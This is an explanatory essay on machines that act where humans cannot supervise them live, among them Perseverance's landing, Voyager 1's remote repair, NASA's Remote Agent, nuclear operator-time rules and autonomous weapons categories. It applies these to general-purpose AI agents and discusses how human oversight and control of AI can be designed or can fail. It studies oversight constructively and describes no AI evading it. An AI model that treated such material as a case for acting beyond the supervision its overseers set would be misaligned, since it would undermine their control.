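# Autonomous systems that humans cannot supervise while they act: space probes, undersea vehicles, lost links and machine-speed defence

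## What does supervising a machine involve?

When the rover Perseverance reached Mars on 18 February 2021, its descent through the atmosphere took about seven minutes and its radio signals took more than eleven minutes to reach Earth, according to NASA JPL's *Perseverance Rover's Entry, Descent and Landing Profile*. By the time engineers learned that the descent had begun, the rover was already on the ground, so no command they sent in response could have changed the landing.

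Perseverance is one of many machines that must act where nobody can watch or correct them in time. Signals take too long to reach some of them, others have no link to their operators, and others deal with events that are over before a person could react. Space probes, robots under sea ice, drones that have lost their radio link, protective equipment and some network-defence software all work this way at least part of the time, and nearly all of them do a narrow job. In the last few years developers have also begun to build general-purpose agents, AI systems that pursue open-ended goals across many domains and devise their own means, often by writing code. Does the need to run some machines unsupervised justify running general-purpose agents that way too, or only machines confined to one kind of work?

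### Before, during and after

People can supervise a machine before, during and after it acts, and a machine described as "unsupervised" may lack only some of this supervision. Before it acts, people design it, test it and decide what it may do on its own, which is pre-authorisation. While it acts, a person may watch it and be able to correct or stop it before harm is done, which is live supervision. Afterwards, people read the data it recorded, work out what went wrong and send a repair.

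Physical limits usually remove only live supervision. Engineers had stored every command for Perseverance's landing on board ahead of time, as NASASpaceflight's *NASA, Perseverance in epicly successful entry, descent, and landing at Jezero Crater* (2021) describes, so there was a great deal of human judgement in those seven minutes. People had exercised it in advance. (The word "usually" matters: a robot that never comes back from under the ice takes its data with it, and then the supervision afterwards is gone too.)

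*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system and intervene when the risk calls for it. Intervening requires enough understanding to recognise trouble and enough causal influence to do something about it. The engineers following Perseverance's landing could recognise trouble, but only eleven minutes late, and they had no influence over the rover until it was on the ground.

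Gaube and colleagues describe both real-time oversight, in which someone halts or overrides a single output, and systemic oversight, in which developers look at a system's behaviour over days or weeks and then redesign or retrain it. By that standard, a team that finds a fault in last month's records and rewrites the software is overseeing the machine. But the rewrite can only help in later cases, so it is no use to a machine that does something once, such as landing.

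The loss of live supervision matters most when actions are irreversible. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) treats real-time intervention as a requirement for agents that take such actions, and lists its components as prompts for confirmation before high-impact steps, an undo function where technically feasible, and limits on the agent's independence that the deploying organisation can adjust. During a Mars landing, a confirmation prompt would reach Earth only after touchdown, and a crash could not be undone. Only the limits would still work, and people have to set those before the machine acts. Whatever live supervision would have contributed has to come from earlier work or not at all. Gaube and colleagues list what should happen when effective oversight is impossible among the questions the field still has to answer.

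### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and soldiers use three terms to describe a person's role while a machine operates. With a human in the loop, the machine waits for a person's decision before taking a critical action. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, it acts without further intervention once someone has switched it on.

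The clearest official version of these definitions concerns weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, describes the categories of weapon in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. A human-supervised weapon can engage targets while operators monitor it and can stop it. A lethal autonomous weapon selects and engages targets by itself after activation. The categories depend mainly on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, so a technically crude weapon can count as autonomous and a very sophisticated one as semi-autonomous.

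Humans still make decisions about weapons that operate with them out of the loop. The directive requires that commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that this covers broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not require manual control of it. Developers must test the system against adversaries who adapt. Senior officials must approve it before formal development and again before it goes into the field, and if machine learning later changes how it operates, it must be tested again. This is supervision of the first kind, done in advance. The written requirements are extensive, but they depend on the institution that enforces them, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review for urgent military need.

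A person on the loop can be a supervisor in name only. Someone who has half a second to veto a decision, or whose screen is too crowded to read, has the responsibility but not the means to prevent harm. Gaube and colleagues warn that such badly designed oversight produces an illusion of control. *AI Agents Under EU Law* cites Fink's legal analysis of the oversight article in the EU's AI Act, in which the overseer risks becoming a "liability sponge", blamed for failures that he or she could not realistically have stopped. When a machine acts faster than people can follow, putting an operator at a console may therefore add very little safety, and it can make everybody else less careful.

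Keeping a person in the loop causes the opposite problem, delay. If an agent stops completely each time it needs approval, the organisation running it has a reason to require fewer approvals. *AI Agents Under EU Law* proposes software that traces which planned steps depend on the one awaiting a decision, holds only those, and lets the rest continue. This is sensible where the wait is a nuisance, but it doesn't help a lander, because each of its steps depends on the one before.

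### Which part of the job is automated?

"In, on or out" gives the whole machine one label, but the human's role in most machines is more mixed. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank's 1978 scale had the same weakness. It ranked automation on ten levels, from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores the human. The scale became very influential, rather to Sheridan's surprise.

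Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the job into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. A radiology example from Gaube and colleagues illustrates this, although they do not use these terms. An AI tool analyses head scans for acute bleeding, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability. The analysis is heavily automated, but a radiologist still makes the diagnosis and clinicians treat the patient. During the descent to Mars, by contrast, all four stages ran without people, because no one on Earth could have contributed to any of them in time.

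The risks differ by stage. When a machine gathers too much data or sorts it badly, someone has a chance to notice, but that chance may be gone if the machine also decides and acts. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore advise more caution about automating decisions when a wrong one would do serious harm. They make an exception when a person would have too little time to respond, in which case a high degree of automation can be justified despite the high stakes.

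In 1999, Toshiyuki Inagaki, who studies how people and automation share control, explained the reasoning in terms of a window, the time after something goes wrong in which a person or machine must correct it. The window is very short if an airliner's engine fails just before the speed at which the crew is committed to taking off. Inagaki's model gives control to the automation when the human cannot respond effectively within the window.

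This is probably the best general argument for letting a machine act unsupervised, but it applies only to a single decision with a single deadline. The pilot must either stop or go, and designers can work out the right answer for each speed and runway long before the flight. It doesn't justify automating everything else the aircraft does that day, when there is time to consult a person.

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects, in a 2020 paper hosted by the STS Roundtable, that a single scale of automation levels can only represent cases in which more automation means less human control. He thinks the four stages refine the scheme but still imply that full automation is the goal. His objection to the single scale seems right, because an automatic system that works within limits people have set, and stops where they told it to, may give them more control over the outcome than a manual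 system they operate badly.

### Autonomy and generality

Autonomy is how much a system does without people, and generality is how many kinds of task it can do. People often confuse the two, perhaps because the systems now in the news tend to have both.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, treat autonomy and generality as separate dimensions of an AI agent, along with efficacy (how much it can affect its surroundings) and the complexity of its goals. Their six-step scale of autonomy runs from a system that can act only as the person in charge of it dictates to one that performs all tasks without oversight or control. They adapted it from the levels used for self-driving cars, which shows how easily generality can get mixed back into a measure of autonomy. A Level 4 car drives with no help from a driver under specific conditions, and a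 Level 5 car does so under all conditions. When the Level 4 car is within its conditions, its driver has as little to do as the driver of a Level 5 car. The two levels differ in the range of situations the car can handle, which is much closer to generality than to autonomy.

Four familiar kinds of machine show how much the two properties can differ. The chatbot among them is a program built on a language model, which is an AI model that is trained on large amounts of text, and often images, and can be given many kinds of task in words.

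| Machine | Autonomy | Generality |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | High: it can run for years with nobody attending to it | Minimal: one measurement and one switch |
| Mars rover | High between instructions from Earth | Low: driving, taking samples and looking after itself on one planet |
| Chatbot | Low: it answers when someone asks, and a person decides what to do with the answer | High: almost anything a user can put into words |
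| General-purpose agent | High: it plans and carries out long series of steps by itself | High: many domains, with means it devises as it goes |

Thermostats and rovers have long run without live supervision, while chatbots came into wide use with a person reading their answers. A general-purpose agent combines the independence of a thermostat with the breadth of a chatbot, so a good record for either is weak evidence of how the combination will perform.

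Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that the same model can have a very different profile depending on the tools and environment that developers give it, so it may take little to turn a chatbot into an agent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. It grades agents by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. It also shows how one agent with one set of tools could work at any of these five levels. A very capable agent that must consult its user before each action has low autonomy. If that is right, as seems likely, an agent's ability is not by itself a reason to let it act without human involvement. Perseverance landed alone because of the distance to Mars, whereas an agent in an office network usually works alone because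 somebody has chosen to let it.

*Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) cites a second sense of "autonomy" from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, in which an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of on what it perceives and learns. A lander carrying out a stored sequence would score rather low on that measure, even though nobody can interrupt it. The first sense matters for supervision, because a machine that nobody can stop needs checking beforehand, regardless of whether its behaviour was learned or written in. But the second sense bears on how hard that checking will be, because designers can read through the knowledge they put in but not what the machine will learn later.

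### What people authorise in advance

People who cannot supervise a system while it acts need to describe beforehand what they are permitting it to do. A system's operating domain is the set of conditions and tasks for which they designed and checked it. Directive 3000.09, for example, requires an autonomous weapon to complete its engagements within a time frame and geographic area that match the commander's intentions. Outside those limits, the tests give little indication of what the weapon will do.

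The action set is everything a machine is technically able and permitted to do. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* describes a hypothetical agent whose only tool is a calculator. It could process large volumes of sums in the background, unsupervised, and the worst it could do is get them wrong. Its small action set makes high autonomy tolerable, because a designer can consider what each possible action might break.

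A fallback state is a condition in which a machine can wait for help without further harm. An autonomous weapon that cannot stay within its limits must end the engagement or ask its operator for more input. Once the engagement is over, it can wait. Some machines do not always have a fallback state. A rover can sit still on the Martian surface until Earth replies, but it cannot pause during its descent through the atmosphere, so its designers had to get the whole descent right in advance.

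All of this assumes that someone can write the description, which might be one line for a thermostat and is a very long document for a rover. But an agent that writes and runs its own programs can add to its action set while it works. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) oppose building systems that do this beyond predefined constraints.

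## When is supervision impossible, too slow or only costly?

No amount of money would have let people on Earth supervise Perseverance's landing, but a firm that lets a software agent pay invoices overnight could hire someone to check them. An argument for leaving the lander unsupervised doesn't necessarily justify leaving the agent unsupervised, so it matters whether people who call supervision "impractical" mean that it is impossible or only that it is expensive.

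### Three times to compare

The test uses three quantities. E, the event time, runs from the first detectable sign of trouble to irreversible harm. D is the round-trip delay plus any wait for contact, such as the hours until a relay satellite passes overhead. H is the time a trained person who is on duty and watching needs to notice the problem, understand it and decide what to do.

Live supervision works if D + H is shorter than E. If it isn't, the reason may be one of these:

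- Supervision is impossible if D alone exceeds E. Even someone who decided instantly would be too late.
- It is too slow if D is shorter than E but D + H is longer. A command could arrive in time, but nobody can work out quickly enough which command to send.
- It is only costly if money would bring D + H below E, by paying for staff, antennas, relay satellites or a tether.

The first question should be whether more money would make supervision possible. A robot without a cable may be out of contact for hours, but if a cable would fix that, supervision is only costly. This test has to assume a realistic budget, because with unlimited money almost every case would count as only costly. For example, it is physically possible for a space agency to send astronauts to orbit Mars, where they could talk to a lander with a delay of well under a second. People can disagree about what budget is realistic.

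| Task | Event time (E) | Delay and wait for contact (D) | Time to decide (H) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perseverance's landing | About 7 minutes | More than 22 minutes | Irrelevant | Impossible |
| A robot deep under an ice shelf, about to hit the ice | Minutes | Hours, until it comes back out | Irrelevant | Impossible, unless a tether can reach it |
| The Slammer computer worm of 2003 | About 10 minutes worldwide, much less in any one network | Under a second | Many minutes | Too slow |
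| Choosing a Mars rover's route for the day | Days, because the rover can stay parked | Up to 45 minutes, plus hours until the next contact | Hours | Supervision works |
| The same rover, a metre from a hidden drop | About 25 seconds | At least 6 minutes | Irrelevant | Impossible |
| An office agent about to send a payment | Under a second, or as long as its owners hold the payment | Under a second | A minute or more | Only costly |

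The landing figures are NASA's for Perseverance, with the one-way signal time doubled. The ice-shelf and office rows are rough estimates, but large errors in them would not change the results. The ten minutes for Slammer is roughly how long it took to infect most vulnerable machines.

The rover is in the table twice because the test applies to tasks, not whole machines. A parked rover can safely wait while engineers on Earth plan the next day's route. A rover moving at about 4 centimetres a second takes 25 seconds to cover the last metre before a drop, and no warning from Earth can arrive in that time. It therefore makes sense for people to choose the route and for the rover to check for hazards as it drives.

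### Changing the numbers

Engineers can move a task from one class to another by changing any of the three quantities. A tether brings D close to zero for an undersea robot, but limits where the robot can go. More relay satellites around Mars would shorten the wait for contact but not the minutes a signal takes to cross space, so the Mars landing would stay in the same class. Better alarms and more practice reduce H. Giving each person fewer machines to watch also reduces it, because someone with fifty screens takes longer to notice a change on one of them.

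E is adjustable too, and for software agents it is probably the most important of the three. Gravity determines E for a lander, and the attacker determines it for a network under attack. But when an office agent sends a payment, the harm comes from the agent's own action, so its owners can set E themselves. If their software holds each payment for an hour before releasing it, E rises from under a second to an hour, which gives someone plenty of time to check the payment.

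Agents that trade in fast markets or defend networks are exceptions, because they have to keep up with other traders or attackers. A company with ten thousand agents may reply that no staff could review everything they do, but by this test that is still a matter of cost. Even if supervision costs more than it is worth, that doesn't settle whether the company should run the agents unsupervised or run fewer of them.

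### The Autonomy Necessity Score

de Curtò, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *A Computational Framework for Cross-Domain Mission Design and Onboard Cognitive Decision Support*, tried to put very different machines on a single scale. Their Autonomy Necessity Score is supposed to measure how much autonomy physics forces on a system, as opposed to how much its operators would like it to have. They applied it to seven mission designs from student projects at a Spanish university. The formula is

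score = min(1, log10(t + 1) / 5)

where t is the round-trip delay in seconds. Each tenfold increase in a long delay adds about 0.2, and the score reaches its maximum of 1 at about 100,000 seconds, or 28 hours.

A group of undersea minesweepers, with a delay of 0.1 seconds, scores 0.008. Satellites orbiting Earth score 0.060, a Mars landing scores 0.585, and a swarm of tiny satellites near Jupiter scores 0.743. A set of buoys on a sea of Saturn's moon Titan, where a signal's round trip takes more than two and a half hours, scores 0.796.

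De Curtò and colleagues introduce the score as a measure derived from the ratio of delay to event time (E), and one of their plots compares the two, but the formula uses only delay. For a given delay, a rover therefore gets the same score whether it is choosing tomorrow's route or approaching a drop.

De Curtò and colleagues describe a network of surveillance satellites that must hand over a hypersonic target, one moving at several times the speed of sound, in under half a second. The network has a round-trip delay of one second, so the handover cannot go through the ground, because D is twice E. Yet the network scores only 0.060, and they write that a mission with roughly that score can in principle route every decision through the ground. Their Mars landing takes 7 minutes and has a delay of 14 minutes, so D is twice E there as well. The two tasks are equally impossible to supervise from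 the ground, but their scores differ by a factor of almost ten.

Some of the inputs also look wrong. The paper gives the minesweepers a delay of 0.1 seconds, which does not fit the 3-kilometre acoustic link it also gives them. Sound travels through seawater at about 1,500 metres a second, so a round trip takes about 4 seconds and the score should be about 0.14. For Mars, the paper lists a worst-case round trip of 840 seconds, but its radio link calculation uses 2.25 times the distance between the Earth and the Sun, which light takes about 1,120 seconds to cover one way. Correcting the Mars delay raises the score only slightly, to about 0.67, because the logarithm flattens differences between long delays.

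The score is useful as a rough guide to how long a spacecraft must survive alone, because a machine with a long delay has to look after itself for at least that long whenever something urgent happens. De Curtò and colleagues also say that designers should score each phase of a mission separately and plan for the worst. But delay is a poor guide to which decisions people have to give up.

### Voyager 1

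Voyager 1, which NASA launched in 1977, is the most distant human-made object. The Voyager team told IFLScience that the probe will be one light-day from Earth on 18 November 2026. A light-day is the distance light travels in 24 hours, about 16.09 billion miles according to the event listing *Voyager 1 Reaches One Light Day From Earth*. From then on, a command and its reply will take at least 48 hours, or 172,800 seconds. The formula gives 1.05 for that delay, which the cap reduces to 1. If the score measured the need for autonomy, Voyager 1 would need at least as much as anything else humans have launched.

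People on Earth still run the Voyager mission. Both spacecraft remain in contact, and engineers have been switching off their systems one after another to save power, most recently in April 2026 (EarthSky, 2026). Deciding which science to give up is difficult, but the power declines over years, so waiting two days for an answer does no harm.

The engineers have also repaired Voyager 1 from Earth. In November 2023 the probe began to send back unreadable data. It still received and carried out commands, and the fault seemed to lie in the flight data subsystem, the onboard computer that packages measurements before the radio transmits them. A signal took about 22.5 hours to travel each way, so the engineers waited nearly two days for the result of each attempt at a diagnosis.

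In March 2024 they sent a command that prompted the computer to try different parts of its software. One reply looked unlike the rest, and an engineer worked out that it contained a copy of the computer's entire memory. By comparing this with an older copy, the team found that about 3 per cent of the memory was corrupt, and traced the damage to a single chip. They could not replace the chip, and no free stretch of memory was long enough to hold the code it had contained. So they cut the code into pieces, stored the pieces in different places, and corrected every reference to the old locations.

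They sent the first of these changes, for the code that packages engineering data, on 18 April. Two days later Voyager 1 returned readable data about its own condition for the first time in five months. By June all four of its working instruments were sending usable science data again.

D was about 45 hours, and H was weeks or months because the engineers had to study documents and code from the 1970s. E was longer still. The fault ruined the data but didn't threaten the spacecraft, so the team could work slowly and carefully. D divided by E was at most about 0.01, compared with 2 for the Mars landing.

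Voyager 1 still needs some autonomy. If its antenna drifted away from the Earth, commands might stop getting through and people would have no way to fix it, so the probe has to deal with that kind of fault by itself. But the repair shows that even a two-day delay removes only the urgent decisions from human control.

People can also foresee some problems and send instructions in advance. De Curtò and colleagues calculate that when Mars is on the far side of the Sun, a probe's link to Earth fails at 64 kilobits a second but works at 4. They conclude that the probe must commit to the slower rate beforehand, because no permission could arrive in time. That is right once the link has gone, but astronomers know the date of the alignment years ahead, so engineers can send the instruction weeks before it is needed, as ordinary pre-authorisation.

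### How long does a person need?

H is the hardest of the three to establish. D follows from distance and the contact schedule, and engineers can often model E, but H, the time a person needs, depends on the person, their training, the alarms and how frightening the situation is. Nuclear engineers have had to quantify H anyway, because they must decide which protective actions at a reactor they can leave to the operators.

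American designers of nuclear plants used to follow a "ten-minute rule". In their safety analysis, they could not rely on operators for anything the plant's safety required in the first ten minutes of an accident, though operators were free to act. Bott and Haas, in *Safety Related Operator Action*, a report from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, found that the rule had no written basis and that designers frequently used other margins.

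A committee of the American Nuclear Society tried to replace this custom with a standard. It produced a first draft in 1973, but the Atomic Energy Commission voted against it the following year because it wanted more automation and much longer margins, such as an hour. A 1976 draft required 10 minutes for milder, more common accidents and 20 for rarer, more serious ones. Bott and Haas explain that the margin gave operators time to recover from the initial stress, diagnose the event and plan a response. The committee admitted that it had no data to justify these values, but it thought designers needed a consistent rule more urgently than a perfect one.

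The margin covered only the time operators needed to think. Designers also had to allow time for operators to work the controls and for the equipment to take effect, since a pump takes time to cool anything after it starts. The full condition is therefore stricter than D + H < E, because the delay, the decision, the action and the plant's response must all fit within the event time.

The American Nuclear Society's finished standard, *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984), usually known as ANSI/ANS-58.8, gave designers time tests for deciding whether they could leave an action to an operator or had to automate it. Regulators never fully accepted it. In 1995 an advisory committee of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) advised against using a revised edition to settle the question of operator times, because the committee could not review the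 technical basis. The current edition, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2024), covers how to calculate and validate the time each manual action needs.

European rules are stricter. Germany has long used a threshold of 30 minutes, and Britain uses the same one. ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors at the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, requires automatic protection against faults that develop in less than about 30 minutes. It also quotes International Atomic Energy Agency guidance that suggests 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 for actions elsewhere in the plant.

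The half-hour is a deliberately cautious design rule, and ONR acknowledges that nobody derived it from a study of how long operators take. It rests on the premise that people make the most mistakes immediately after an accident begins, when they are under stress and facing many alarms that they don't yet understand. In simulators, where crews expect trouble, they often begin to respond within a few minutes or even seconds. If analysis shows that operators would need longer than 30 minutes, designers must use the longer time.

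The NRC's *Item B-17*, which dealt with the same question, gives an idea of how large this effect might be. Its analysts assumed that automatic controls fail about once in 10,000 demands, and that trained operators fail once in 100 during the stressful early period and once in 1,000 later on. These figures are assumptions rather than measurements, and the analysts considered the uncertainties very large. On these figures, waiting until the early period has passed makes a person ten times more reliable, but still ten times less reliable than automatic controls. The NRC eventually closed the issue without any new requirement because it judged that better training, simulators and emergency procedures had dealt with the concern.

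Under the 30-minute rule, ONR still expects operators to be able to start a safety system early or step in if it fails, but they must not be able to switch off a system that is correctly responding to a fault. This differs from the usual picture of a human overseer with a stop button. It makes sense because the automatic action is nearly always in the safe direction, such as shutting the reactor down or adding cooling water, and because designers have given the system enough water to keep going without help. The automation's first half-hour of work also lengthens E, which gives people time to take over.

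Some jobs don't need the full half-hour. ONR gives the example of a crane driver who is already in control of the load, has only a few possible faults to recognise, and can make everything safe by stopping. H might be a few seconds for that driver, but it could be more than half an hour for a control-room crew facing an unfamiliar accident, even though both are trained and watching their equipment.

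Plant owners have sometimes been tempted to choose assumptions that give the result they need. NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997) describes the discovery that the emergency water intake at the Prairie Island plant, built to survive an earthquake, could not supply enough water. The owner decided that operators would shut off some of the less important equipment. To give them time, it assumed that a canal with no earthquake protection would remain usable for at least an hour after the earthquake. This assumption lengthened E on paper, and the NRC took enforcement action.

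At the Salem plant, H was the doubtful number. The owner changed the procedure for switching the emergency cooling from one water supply to another, and allowed operators 11.3 minutes to complete it after a small leak. In the worst case, a particular valve would fail to close by itself, giving the crew extra work. The owner had tested crews against the new time limit, but its simulator could not reproduce this failure, so no crew had practised the worst case.

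## How do space probes work without live control?

Space probe designers can't shorten the signal delay, so they mostly try to extend the time available to respond to a problem. For most of a mission, they try to make sure that a craft in trouble can stop and wait for engineers on Earth. A few manoeuvres, such as landing, allow no waiting, so designers have to treat these quite differently.

### Command sequences

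A probe normally follows a list of commands prepared on Earth. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, by Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, describes how this worked in the late 1990s. A large, highly skilled team wrote out the commands in time order and made sure that the list broke none of the craft's known operating rules. This is the most detailed form of pre-authorisation, because people choose every action and its timing in advance. Its weakness is that they have to predict the craft's condition hours or days ahead.

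Rover teams repeat the process every day or so. When Perseverance finishes a drive, it sends back a panorama, which mapping experts compare with pictures from orbit to locate the rover. They then send the rover its position and next instructions. The exchange can take a day or more, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Now Autonomously Pinpoints Its Location on Mars* (2026). Before a weekend or a holiday, planners may write several days of driving in advance. Under one such plan in February 2022, the rover drove 510 metres over three days without intervention from Earth, NASA reported.

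### Fault protection and safe mode

Engineers write command sequences for a craft in working order and rely on fault protection when something goes wrong. Onboard software compares measurements such as temperature, voltage and motor current with preset limits, and a reading outside the limits triggers a prepared response. A mild response might cancel one activity or switch to a spare part. The strongest is safe mode, in which the craft abandons its sequence, turns off whatever it doesn't need, keeps itself powered and warm, and waits for instructions.

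The probe Deep Space 1 went into safe mode on 6 May 1999, and Nayak and colleagues report that its team took about a week to recover it completely. Safe mode is meant to help a craft survive, and Deep Space 1 did, but the episode delayed an experiment and left less time to prepare for an asteroid encounter that July.

The Perseverance rover uses the same principle on a smaller scale. Its software checks the rover's tilt eight times a second and stops the drive if the tilt passes 25 degrees (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2025, *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission*). The rover can then wait where it is for instructions.

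Prepared responses can also cause damage. Between August 2023 and February 2024, Perseverance's steering motors stalled several times when a wheel jammed against a rock. The response to a stall closed the brakes while the motor was still turning too fast, which wears down both the motor and the brakes. Engineers allow each motor only five of these hard stops during the mission, and one motor had three in about five months. They suspended driving and found that pairs of brakes shared a circuit, so the brake on a jammed motor could not close until the other motor in the pair had also stopped. They changed nine settings to make the software slow the motor gently instead.

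Engineers sometimes switch off a safeguard that they decide is too strict. Perseverance measures its progress by tracking features in pictures of the ground (visual odometry), and stops if this keeps failing. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes how, in late 2024, the rover reached a 75-metre stretch so featureless that two drives ended this way. For the next drive, planners disabled the usual response and required only one successful measurement every 20 metres. Because the rover was parked, they could consider the risk carefully first. They knew from its design that it could free itself even after turning its wheels for 20 metres without moving, and the ground there was firm.

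### Critical sequences

A probe that arrives at another planet must fire its engine at the right time, and for long enough, or it will fly past. If safe mode cancelled the burn, there might be no second chance. Engineers call a burn like this a critical sequence, and they reverse the usual priority of fault protection while it runs. Fault protection must then keep the sequence going, for example by switching to a backup computer and continuing from the same point.

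Landing on Mars is the most complicated critical sequence that NASA has performed repeatedly. During the last part of Perseverance's approach, engineers corrected its course and sent it their best estimate of its position. Five days before landing, they sent the command that started the landing sequence, according to Digital Trends. The capsule later separated from the part of the spacecraft that had carried it from Earth and entered the atmosphere at about 20,000 kilometres an hour.

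The first important decision Perseverance made alone was when to open its parachute. Earlier landers opened theirs as soon as they had slowed to a suitable speed. Perseverance used a new method, Range Trigger, which timed the opening by the distance left to the target. The heat shield still covered the radar and landing camera, so the software could not have scanned the terrain below, although *Astronomy* described the method that way. It had to rely on its running estimate of its position, so the timing depended heavily on the accuracy of the position engineers had sent beforehand.

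About 20 seconds after the parachute opened, the heat shield dropped away. Radar began measuring altitude, and a camera photographed the ground. Software then matched features in the pictures to an onboard map, a technique called Terrain-Relative Navigation. According to SciTechDaily, people had already marked the safest areas on that map, and the software picked the safest spot that the craft could still reach.

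The Martian atmosphere is so thin that the parachute could slow the craft only to about 300 kilometres an hour, according to *'7 minutes of terror'* (2021). The craft therefore cut the parachute loose and used rockets for the rest of the descent. It steered towards the chosen spot and lowered the rover to the ground on cables.

Perseverance's software thus chose a moment and a place, but it chose the place from a map people had already graded for danger. It could not postpone the landing or pick another crater. NASA had to automate the descent because of the signal delay to Earth, but it did not have to choose Jezero Crater, which has cliffs, dunes and boulder fields. JPL, the NASA laboratory that built the rover, considered a landing there possible only because of the two new techniques. Better automation let people accept a site that was more dangerous but more interesting to scientists.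 The landing worked, but it is a single case, and other landers have crashed.

### Remote Agent

In May 1999 NASA tried giving a spacecraft, Deep Space 1, goals instead of commands. NASA had launched it in October 1998 to test 12 new technologies, including Remote Agent, a program that could work out which commands to issue to achieve a goal.

Nayak and colleagues, who built Remote Agent, divided it into four parts:

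- A mission manager held the goals for the whole run and selected those for the next period.
- A planner turned these goals into a schedule that respected the craft's constraints. If there was too little time to photograph every asteroid on the list, it dropped the less important ones.
- An executive broke each item in the schedule into commands, sent them, and monitored the results.
- A program called Livingstone compared readings from the craft with a model of how its parts should behave. From any mismatch it inferred which part had failed, and it recommended a repair to the executive.

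If no repair worked, the executive was supposed to abandon the plan, put the craft into a safe state and obtain a new plan. Ground controllers or the craft's ordinary fault protection could disable Remote Agent with a single command. Nayak and colleagues thought this safeguard did much to persuade the managers of Deep Space 1 to accept the experiment.

The managers also limited what Remote Agent could do. The team had prepared a 12-hour trial followed by a six-day run. In March 1999 the managers ruled out switching off the camera because they were worried about the effect on its temperature. They allowed only about 12 hours of thrust from the ion engine, to keep the probe on course for its asteroid. The team cut the six-day run to two days. Then the safe-mode episode in May used up the time for the 12-hour trial, so Remote Agent went straight to the harder two-day run.

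It took control shortly after 11 a.m. California time on Monday 17 May. The planner searched for a plan in an order its builders had not seen in ground tests, which immediately worried them. They later discovered that the file of asteroid targets on the craft differed from the one used in the tests, so the planner had correctly solved a slightly different problem.

The team had prepared four simulated failures, which Remote Agent treated as real. The first made the camera appear stuck in the on position. Remote Agent made a new plan that allowed for the power the camera would use, according to JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999).

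Around 7 a.m. on Tuesday, Remote Agent failed to send the command to shut down the ion engine. The component that issued commands had stopped while others kept running, according to SpaceDaily's *Bug In Deep Space Infects HAL* (1999). The craft was in no danger, so engineers left the program on while they collected data, then halted it from the ground at 4:10 p.m. By then Remote Agent had met about 70 per cent of its objectives. The cause was a timing error that had not appeared in about 3,000 runs on Earth.

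Engineers quickly wrote a correction, but the managers would not let them send it because nobody had tested it enough. Overnight, the team designed and tested a new six-hour run that would use the faulty software. The managers approved it because they judged that the error was very unlikely to recur in so short a time.

On Friday 21 May Remote Agent dealt with the other three simulated failures. It restarted an electronics unit, recognised that a sensor had failed rather than the device it measured, and switched to other thrusters when one was stuck off. A real problem also occurred when supporting software failed to confirm a change in the ion engine, so Remote Agent stopped the engine's start-up sequence. Its internal record of the craft's condition was wrong for the rest of the run, but this did no harm. The team counted all its objectives as met.

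Remote Agent planned and acted by itself, but people supervised it live around the clock, except when the craft turned away from Earth to photograph asteroids and lost contact. When a problem arose, the engineers needed about nine hours to understand it well enough to stop the program. They had that time because an ion engine pushes so gently that a few extra hours of thrust were tolerable.

### Why did NASA not repeat it?

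Ron Garret led the development of one of Remote Agent's four main components. Garret (2012), in *The Remote Agent Experiment*, called it a great technological success but a "political disaster". He said that the experiment was the reason NASA had not flown an autonomous mission since, and presented it as a failed attempt to change a large, bureaucratic organisation. (He also said that Remote Agent had control for three days, whereas JPL counts 29 hours and then another six.)

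Nayak and colleagues had concluded the opposite. They believed the project had made NASA missions more willing to use highly autonomous systems, and pointed out that NASA's Ames Research Center and JPL had nominated it for the agency's Software of the Year award. But they were writing within weeks of the flight, while Garret could look back on nearly thirteen years of later missions, so his account of what happened next is probably more reliable.

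He may be less reliable on the reason. Deep Space 1 was cruising between planets, and people on Earth could have made most of Remote Agent's decisions in time. Doug Bernard, who managed the project at JPL, promoted the technology partly as a way to fly missions that would otherwise cost too much or need too many controllers. The obstacle to human supervision was therefore mostly cost. A manager weighing some salaries against the risk to a $150 million spacecraft could reasonably have chosen to pay the salaries, regardless of politics.

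### What became routine

Driving a rover was a much better reason for autonomy. A rover wastes most of the day if it can travel only as far as people can see in yesterday's pictures, but if it drives further, it will meet obstacles nobody on Earth knew about.

Perseverance's driving software, AutoNav, builds a map of the ground from pairs of camera images. It looks up to about 15 metres ahead, according to Futurism's *NASA Now Letting Mars Rover Drive Autonomously*. It plans a path around rocks and steep slopes to the next waypoint. For each short stretch, it predicts how far the wheels might slip, where they could end up, and whether the rover's underside would clear the ground. AutoNav doesn't detect sand, so planners on Earth mark sandy areas as keep-out zones before the drive.

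Older rovers used self-driving software sparingly. Perseverance has a second computer for processing images, which lets it plan its route while driving. It therefore travels about as fast when it steers itself as when people plan the route, so planners have little reason to avoid self-driving. On 19 June 2025 it drove 411.7 metres, the most any rover has covered in one Martian day, and steered itself for 403 of them.

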